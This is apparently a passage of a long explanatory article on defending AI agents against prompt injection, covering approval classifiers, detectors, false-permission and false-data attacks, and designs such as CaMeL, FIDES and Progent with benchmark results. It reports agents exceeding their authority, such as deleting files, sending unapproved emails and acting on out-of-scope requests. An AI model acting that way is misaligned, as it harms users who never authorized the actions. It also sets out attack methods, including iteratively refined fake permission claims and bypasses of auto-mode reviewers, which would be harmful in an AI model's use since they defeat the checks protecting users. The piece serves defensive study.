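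Reviewing every edit would slow down routine coding and block many unfinished changes that never do any harm. Waiting until the agent runs or publishes a change leaves fewer chances to stop it. Auto mode now combines the two approaches by letting the agent edit freely inside the project, while its rules block a commit or push that would cause secrets to leak when the code runs.

The classifier can also see a command and still be unable to tell what it will do because, as Zhang and colleagues noted, the same build command can do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin that used the same request and command and differed only in the tool's code.

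With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. On a second benchmark, with 682 tasks and a wider range of dangers, auto mode reduced harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. These results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product, because Wu, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a different company's model as the agent.

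Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container and runs the command there with no network access, holding back the output.
2. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report.
3. A model compares the report with the user's request.
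4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, using the same two models, it reduced harm to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects and 10.0% on the larger benchmark. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' own test software, Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The same model blocked 61.8% of them when it received the full conversation without a report of the effects. Without that report, nothing the model received distinguished the harmful tasks from their harmless twins, so it couldn't separate them just by being more cautious.

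Caper was tested by the people who built it, and neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to it. A malicious program could run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later. Caper also can't undo effects outside the container, such as a sent email, so it would do little for the mail assistant unless the mail service could hold messages until they were approved. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside Codex's default sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't operate.

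### Better than a tired user, but no guarantee

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their reviewers by comparing them with what users do in practice. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did, and the data from flagged sessions also favor the classifier, although users chose their own mode. OpenAI compares its reviewer with what happens when users switch to full access. After people reported in July that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often with full access on and the sandbox and Auto-review both off (quoted in Willison, 2026). For those users, even an imperfect reviewer would probably have been an improvement.

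Willison worries more about deliberate attacks than about accidents. A test's average miss rate doesn't account for an attacker who searches for actions that will get through. In OpenAI's testing, people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox.

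The most favourable evidence on deliberate attacks comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier can account for very little of this result, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without extra safeguards. Auto-review may have made a larger difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, though full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

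Zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. The attacks had been tailored to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not to any of the tested models.

Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in what he put at 80% of attempts. In a few runs, the classifier then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. Willison later agreed with a commenter that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows that resisting planted instructions isn't enough to keep an attacker out.

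Rehberger and Willison conclude that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to cloud credentials. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to first adjust the sandbox to cover their normal work, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

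## Can an agent be made to recognise untrusted content and treat it safely?

Sandboxes and reviewers take effect after the agent has chosen a harmful call. Developers also try to prevent that choice by training the model to give outside text less weight, scanning the text before the model reads it, or labelling it with its source. These measures now work well against familiar kinds of planted instructions, but much less well against planted false information or claims of permission.

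### Instructions and data in one stream

In the mail example, the model receives the user's request and the strangers' calendar entries as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the parts, but these are also tokens, and the model learns what they mean only through training.

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, where text that someone types into a web form becomes part of a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent to parameterised queries.

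In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier compares language models to the old telephone network, which also mixed data with commands. He argues that language models can't separate the two as the telephone network could, because their usefulness comes from letting input change what they do.

Agents rely on untrusted content in ordinary work. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only from a search result, so outside data has to influence its next call. The same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. The agent needs the identifier to do what the user asked, but obeying the added request would give the report to someone the user never chose. Ignoring search results entirely would prevent that leak, but the agent then couldn't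 send Alice the report.

Users sometimes want the agent to follow outsiders' requests. A user who tells an assistant to answer routine questions in the inbox lets the senders decide, within limits, what the assistant does. A rule against following any request in an email would make this task impossible.

### Training and detection

Model developers train models to rank instructions by source, usually with the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text from tools last. One method uses pairs of answers to a prompt that contains a planted instruction. One answer sticks to the user's task and the other obeys the planted instruction, and the model is trained to prefer the first.

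Models have become much better at handling untrusted content safely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early benchmark with 1,054 test cases, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.2% of 935 planted instructions, or about two, succeeded against an agent built on GPT-5.2 with no defence beyond the model's own training.

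The tests used different attacks and tasks, and Syed and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly. A low success rate for one set of attacks doesn't mean the rate will be low for another. In the Trajectory Labs test, for example, attacks succeeded far more often against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can make an agent far less likely to obey planted instructions, but it can't guarantee that the agent will resist every one.

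A detector is a separate model that scans incoming text for signs of an attack. The harness can then block the text or warn the agent, as Claude Code's auto mode does. In the test by Choi and colleagues, Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions (34.9%). GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of the instructions regardless, so the detector could have added little protection in that test.

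An alert from a detector means that a text resembles attacks the detector was trained on, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the text is safe. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. The detector also has to process the attacker's text, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* cites earlier research in which planted text manipulated detectors.

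### Emails that differ in one clause

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested these defences on emails without any familiar attack wording. They generated 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by only one clause. One version included a claim that the assistant already had permission to reply, for example under a company policy. The neutral version might instead include a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

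Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired each email with two user requests. One asked only for a summary or something similar, so the assistant was supposed to send nothing, whatever the email claimed. The other authorized replies, so the assistant was supposed to send one.

They first gave the emails, without the user's request, to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2. They measured the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen email that claims permission than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, slightly better.

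A detector could probably learn to spot a sender's claim to have permission, but if it flagged every such claim, it would also flag those from senders who really do have permission. To decide which claims to flag, it would at least need to know what the user had authorized, which it can't learn from the email alone.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then tested the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of it with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

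| User's request and version of the email | Correct rate | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, neutral email | 0% | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only, email claims permission | 0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorized, neutral email | About 100% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorized, email claims permission | About 100% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When an email falsely claimed that a reply was authorized, the safety-trained model replied in 88.2% of cases and the base model in 54.0%. Both models replied nearly as often to neutral emails, so the false claim made little difference. Their main failure was ignoring the limits of the user's request.

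Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have covered only familiar attack wording, or assumed a simpler setting in which an agent should never act on outside text. Their instructions to the assistant allowed it to act when appropriate and told it to send emails without asking the user first. These instructions probably raised the rates for both models. The result is a warning about one training method on one older model, and doesn't show that safety training generally makes agents worse.

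The extra training also made SecAlign less likely to report more obvious attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked both models to summarize emails containing 4,300 attacks written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. An agent that ignores an attack without reporting it protects the user that time, but the user doesn't learn that someone is trying to attack them.

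More capable models also sometimes exceeded what the user had authorised, even without an attacker. In 300 simulated conversations, the user let the agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, who later asked for something outside that scope. Without any earlier examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agent had first handled between one and ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of in-scope requests, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act.

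Clearer instructions helped too. In another test, a colleague's message combined a permitted task, such as updating a tracker, with a request to email someone outside the company. The user had not approved that email, but GPT-5.2 sent it in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

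A determined attacker did far better than these averages suggest. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails that falsely claimed permission and revise them after each failure. The attacking model eventually succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It had the assistant's instructions and up to 45 attempts per scenario, which a real attacker might not have, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

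### When a false permission looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think better training and detection can't fully solve the problem of untrusted content. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. According to the theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, so a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions.

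One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. To decide whether to pay, an agent would need to know five things:

- The sender is whoever really made the request, who may not be the person named in the email.
- The receiver is whoever would get the money.
- The subject is whoever's data or interests are at stake, in this case mainly the company's.
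- The information type, which here includes the type of action, is a payment.
- The transmission principle is the condition that makes the action acceptable, in this case the department head's approval.

An attacker can lie about any of these. If the lie would make the payment appropriate were it true, an agent that can't check it has no way to tell the attack from an honest request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first make this argument informally, then prove a limited version of it, which runs as follows:

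1. The agent receives the refund email and has no means of checking the approval.
2. In one possible situation, the department head really approved the refund, so the agent should pay. In another, an attacker invented the approval, so it should not.
3. The agent has exactly the same information in both situations. It must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both.
4. The probability of wrongly paying the attacker is p, and the probability of wrongly refusing the honest employee is 1 − p. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

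An agent that always pays lets through every attack of this kind, but one that always refuses also blocks every honest request that looks the same. A policy in between only trades one kind of error for the other. The same informal argument applies to persuasion. An email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company could lose the account. If that is true, a quick reply serves the user, but an attacker could write the same sentence.

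The proof does not depend on how language models work. A human clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, as would a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Better models can still avoid many mistakes, including most of those in the paired-email test, where the user's request already determined that the assistant should not reply.

The proof no longer applies if the agent can verify the claim. Suppose the company records approvals in its expense system, and the harness looks up the refund there before paying. Only the honest request has a matching record, so the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and also mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity and asking the user. They reply that each method can verify only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others.

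That reply matters most for an agent meant to act on any plausible message. A company could instead allow refunds only when a matching record exists, so an attacker would gain nothing by inventing an urgent client. Verification has limits, though. A digital signature can show who sent a message but not whether it is true, and users who must confirm every claim may start approving them out of habit.

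The argument also doesn't rule out a secure system that gives up some usefulness. If an assistant takes permission only from the user's own messages, then p = 0 for permissions claimed in emails, and every such attack fails. However, the assistant also ignores genuine approvals that arrive by email. If 10 of 1,000 refund emails make false claims, for example, refusing all 1,000 would stop the 10 attacks but leave a person to handle the 990 honest requests. A company might accept that for payments but not for meeting confirmations.

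Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think defences can help, but conclude that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between letting some attacks through and blocking some legitimate requests. The proof supports this only where the agent has to act on claims it can't check, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show every deployment involves such claims.

### Labels that record where content came from

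A harness can often verify where a piece of text came from. Developers can put this information in the prompt, for example by placing an email between tags that mark it as outside data. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made prompt injection harder, but the model may still misinterpret the tags. The harness can also keep the source information in its own records, where text in an email can't alter it.

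Even a correct label only identifies where content came from. In the quarterly report example, the file's identifier and the request to send a copy elsewhere come from the same search result, so they have the same label. The agent should use the identifier and ignore the request, but a rule based only on the label would have to accept both or reject both.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes SARA, a system that tracks where a suggested action came from separately from whether it is authorized. A model examines each tool result in isolation and records whether the text suggests an action, without deciding whether it is malicious. SARA keeps that record for the rest of the task. Before a call with real effects runs, SARA checks whether the user's request and the results of earlier authorized calls together support the action and its details. An address that first appeared in a planted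 request therefore doesn't become acceptable just because it appears again later.

At most 0.63% of attacks succeeded in SARA's four main test settings. Its rule that outside content can't add a recipient or an operation would also stop many false claims of permission, but it would refuse genuine permissions that arrive the same way. SARA lets outside content supply facts and identifiers for a task the user has authorized, because the agent couldn't finish the task otherwise. It still depends on those facts being correct.

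### False data can misdirect an agent too

Choi and colleagues showed in July 2026 that false data can misdirect an agent without any planted instruction. A tool result often mixes data that an outsider controls with data that a service vouches for. In an email, for example, the outsider writes the body, but the mail service supplies the sender's address. They found that models can mistake part of the body for information from the service. The agent then continues with the user's task using false information chosen by the attacker.

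This can cause serious harm. In demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, a web agent that was only supposed to summarize product reviews pressed a purchase button. Coding agents ran a stranger's command because they attributed it to a project's maintainer, or accepted a code change they had never examined. The team demonstrated such failures in several released products and reported them to the vendors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

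Approval prompts offered little protection. One browser agent asked before clicking but didn't say what it was about to click. The coding agents showed the user their reasoning, but it relied on the same false data and made the action look justified. Weng's condition that a trusted program should generate the description directly from the action would help with the browser agent. However, a correctly described command can still come from the wrong person.

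Of 108 false-data attacks, 49.1% succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted almost all planted instructions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the attacks. Another safeguard, which used a model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 and flagged 14, but it identified the false data as the reason in only one case. The agent's actions matched the request, so a reviewer looking for departures from the user's task had little to find.

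Choi and colleagues also measured how much some defences reduced the agent's usefulness, by counting how many of 96 ordinary tasks it completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters added to genuine field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules that limit tool calls and their details | 22.2% | 81.4% |
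| Strict tracking of outside data | 0% | 36.5% |

The harness adds the random characters, which an outsider can't predict, to the names of genuine fields and instructs the model to trust only those fields. This reduced the agent's usefulness only slightly, but it helped less when the agent had to process a whole list, such as when adding up transactions.

The strict version of the software stopped every attack in the test. It isolated untrusted content from the model that plans the task, tracked outside data through the agent's work, and blocked uses that broke its policy. It also tracked indirect influence, such as when outside data determined the next step. But the agent completed only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with about 83 without the defence. A less strict version let 23.1% of the attacks through, partly because a bug caused some data to lose its label.

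Labels also can't establish whether data is true. If a colleague enters a meeting at the wrong time, the calendar can correctly identify the author, but the assistant will still send the boss a wrong schedule. The assistant would need another source, such as the room-booking system, to discover the mistake.

### The UK position on eliminating prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers can eliminate prompt injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in December 2025 that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He advises organizations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains whatever defences they use, and to be wary of products that claim to stop it.

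David C's argument rests on how current models work, so a new kind of model that separated instructions from data could in principle prove him wrong. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would still apply to such a model whenever it had to act on a claim it couldn't check. Planted instructions rarely succeed against recent models, but this contradicts neither argument, since both allow for defences that make attacks succeed less often.

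The NCSC's more recent advice concentrates on limiting what agents can do. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents. David C had already recommended safeguards that don't depend on a language model, along with logs of failed tool calls. He argues that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so early failures may give the defender a warning.

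For some tasks, the safest choice may be not to use an agent. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Australia's national cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, led the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), working with the NCSC and partners in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. For repetitive tasks, the agencies recommend considering alternatives that may carry less risk, including dropping work that has little value.

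## Which system designs stop untrusted content from choosing actions?

Developers can assume that planted text will sometimes fool an agent's model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take this approach. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe more limited agents that might. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings.

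The rule also covers what the agent writes. For example, a reply could contain a link that carries private data to an attacker, or text that later misleads another agent.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

The action selector is the strictest of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A customer service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Nothing in the order can mislead the model, because the model doesn't read it. But a developer has to write every action in advance, and the agent can't interpret the results.

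Plan-then-execute is more flexible. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Results from earlier calls can fill in the details of later ones but can't add a call.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer. Suppose a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounting department. Each model answers yes or no when asked if its file is an invoice, and the agent then gathers the matching files and sends the email. A malicious file can get itself wrongly included, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

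The dual model pattern uses a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads the data but has no tools. Code-then-execute extends this pattern by having the privileged model write a complete program, which ordinary software then runs. The program can call tools and send text to quarantined models.

Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once the agent no longer needs it. It mainly protects against harmful text in the user's own message. Suppose a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the message into a database search for current offers. The harness then deletes the message, so it can't influence how the model presents the results.

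Three of these patterns suit the request to send today's schedule to the boss:

- With plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading today's calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. It then reads the calendar and writes the message.
- With the dual model pattern, a quarantined model writes the message. The harness stores the text as a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. When the privileged model calls the mail tool, the harness inserts the text.
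- With code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and sends the result to the boss.

The boss's address comes from the user's request in all three versions. This protects the choice of recipient but not the content of the message, because a model still has to read the calendar to write the message.

Even the recipient is safe only if the user specifies it. When a user asks the assistant to tell "my regular collaborators" about a vacation, the assistant has to find their addresses in old mail, where planted text can influence the choice. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's email, the attacker is the intended recipient, and hidden instructions in that email could lead the assistant to include private information in the reply.

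A fixed plan also protects little if its tools are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. Planted text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

How much usefulness an agent loses under this pattern depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another.

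### How CaMeL runs a planned program

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a code-then-execute system called CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". With CaMeL, the schedule request would go like this:

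1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the calendar entries.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program reads the calendar, the interpreter labels the data with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model turns the entries into a message. The interpreter gives the message labels based on the data that went into it.
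4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the details of the call and their labels against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.
5. If the call breaks the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot explains.

The planned program gives CaMeL control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining an agent's tool calls to a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The program can contain branches, such as sending a different message if the calendar is empty. Untrusted data may determine which branch runs but can't add a new one.

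The labels and policies address a different problem, harmful data inside a permitted call. The CaMeL paper calls the labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tickets, they describe data and don't grant access. A policy on who may read the data would still let a falsified schedule through if the boss may read the user's calendar. A policy against untrusted text in any email would stop the falsified schedule but also keep the assistant from sending the real one.

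Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) used a version with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max. CaMeL stopped every attack, while 21.2% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. But it completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent. In a sample of 200 runs, CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, about 13 times as long as the undefended agent, because it called models repeatedly to write and run its programs. Li and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a competitor to their own system. CaMeL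 may lose less speed and complete more tasks with models that write better programs.

### When an agent can't plan before it reads

Some requests don't contain enough information for a plan. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. An agent that operates a computer through the screen has this problem at every step, since it normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click.

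Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, reply that what appears on a screen is often predictable enough to plan for. Their version of CaMeL writes a program with branches for situations such as a login page or a cookie banner. While the program runs, quarantined models answer yes-or-no questions about the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

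On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, this system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved the performance of some smaller open-source models by up to 19%.

Planning every branch in advance still lets an attacker influence which branch runs. For example, an advertisement might look like a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks it when the program's next step is to dismiss the banner. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies have a hard time preventing it, because a click at a given screen position could do anything. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using another model to check the result, but they were able to design attacks that exploited weaknesses in both checks.

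CaMeL can also fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated a successful attack on a system in which each agent ran CaMeL, though without any data policies. A user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction. The orchestrator includes the summary in its instructions to a notification agent. That agent treats everything from the orchestrator as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the planted text and adds an email to an outside address.

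Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a solution, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In an extended version of AgentDojo with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Despite the 0.2% rate, an attacker who knew about the gap in ordinary CaMeL could still exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

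### Tracking information while the agent works

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent choose its next step after each tool result instead of planning the whole task in advance. Costa and colleagues based it on information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go.

One label records integrity, meaning whether data is trusted. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. The other label records confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla can receive a summary of the two, because only they may read both documents.

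The model's context also has labels. If an untrusted email enters the context, the harness treats every later decision by the model as untrusted. Policies allow the model to take a consequential action only from a trusted context, and to send data only to people who may read it. For some tools that send data, meeting either condition is enough.

These policies alone would stop an agent from doing much after it had read a single email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as in the dual model pattern, and the planning model reveals it only when necessary. Costa and colleagues explain how an agent could check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar:

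1. The harness fetches the emails and stores the untrusted text in variables.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers only yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planning model receives the answer. If it is yes, a quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without reading its contents.

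An outsider can influence the yes-or-no answer, but one bit cannot carry an instruction to the planning model. The policy has to make an exception for such answers because they still come from untrusted data. The outsider can also supply false meeting details.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their results, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed these cases by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attacks that the policies allowed and attacks that only changed the text of an answer. The altered schedule email could fall into one of those groups, so a count of zero doesn't mean that planted text had no effect.

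The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed and the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on the data.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
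| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent and 42% for an ordinary agent with the same policies. Some failures occurred because the model had difficulty with variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

A better model can't prevent the other failures, because the policies cause them by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES can't safely do if a stranger could have written the file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about unverifiable claims leads to the same choice between refusing honest requests and accepting some dishonest ones.

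FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak. It controls where data goes, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after it reads private data.

### Asking the user less often

Several of the same researchers later argued that such comparisons make secure agents look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many real agents ask a person before taking consequential actions. Earlier tests compared secure agents that received no human help with ordinary agents that could act freely. A fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask a person.

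Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the planning model which policies apply, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten tool calls.

With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed fewer tasks overall than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%), but it needed about half as many approvals for the tasks it completed.

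Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt this. Fewer requests might make users more attentive, but an endorsement covers more than an ordinary approval. A user who endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction lets the agent treat that instruction as trusted.

### Checking each call against the task

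CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent around two models and labelled data. Another approach keeps the ordinary agent loop. The model still reads untrusted text and may propose a harmful call, but the harness checks every call against permissions based on the user's task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that its rules don't allow. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

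Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules let the agent only search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail over Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, a narrower rule allows messages only to that name. If another email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need a new permission to do so.

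Progent uses a solver, a program that works out the logical consequences of rules, to check whether a proposed change to the agent's permissions would allow any new calls. Changes that only narrow the permissions take effect automatically, while those that widen them need approval from a person or an automatic setting. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user in these tests by automatically approving every wider permission, so the results measure how well the model wrote and updated the rules, not how well the solver's guarantee works. When people reviewed the rules and every wider permission, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

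*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also warns that planted text could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents this only if someone rejects unsafe changes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve too much or describe their task ambiguously.

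Most policies of this kind apply to the whole task, so when several agents share it, one agent can be allowed an action that only another needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, consider a coding task in which one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker plants an instruction in the test results for the first agent to replace a security key in the project. A policy for the whole task has to allow code edits because the second agent makes them, so it also allows the first agent to replace the key.

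The CapScope system gives each agent separate permissions. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model receives the user's request and a list of file names, and proposes the broadest permissions the task could require. The harness fixes these as the upper limit. Each sub-agent receives only some of them, so the agent that runs the tests can't edit code, no matter what the test results contain.

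Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with text planted in one of five places. They ran each combination of repair and place three times, for 75 runs per arrangement.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has full access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
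| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
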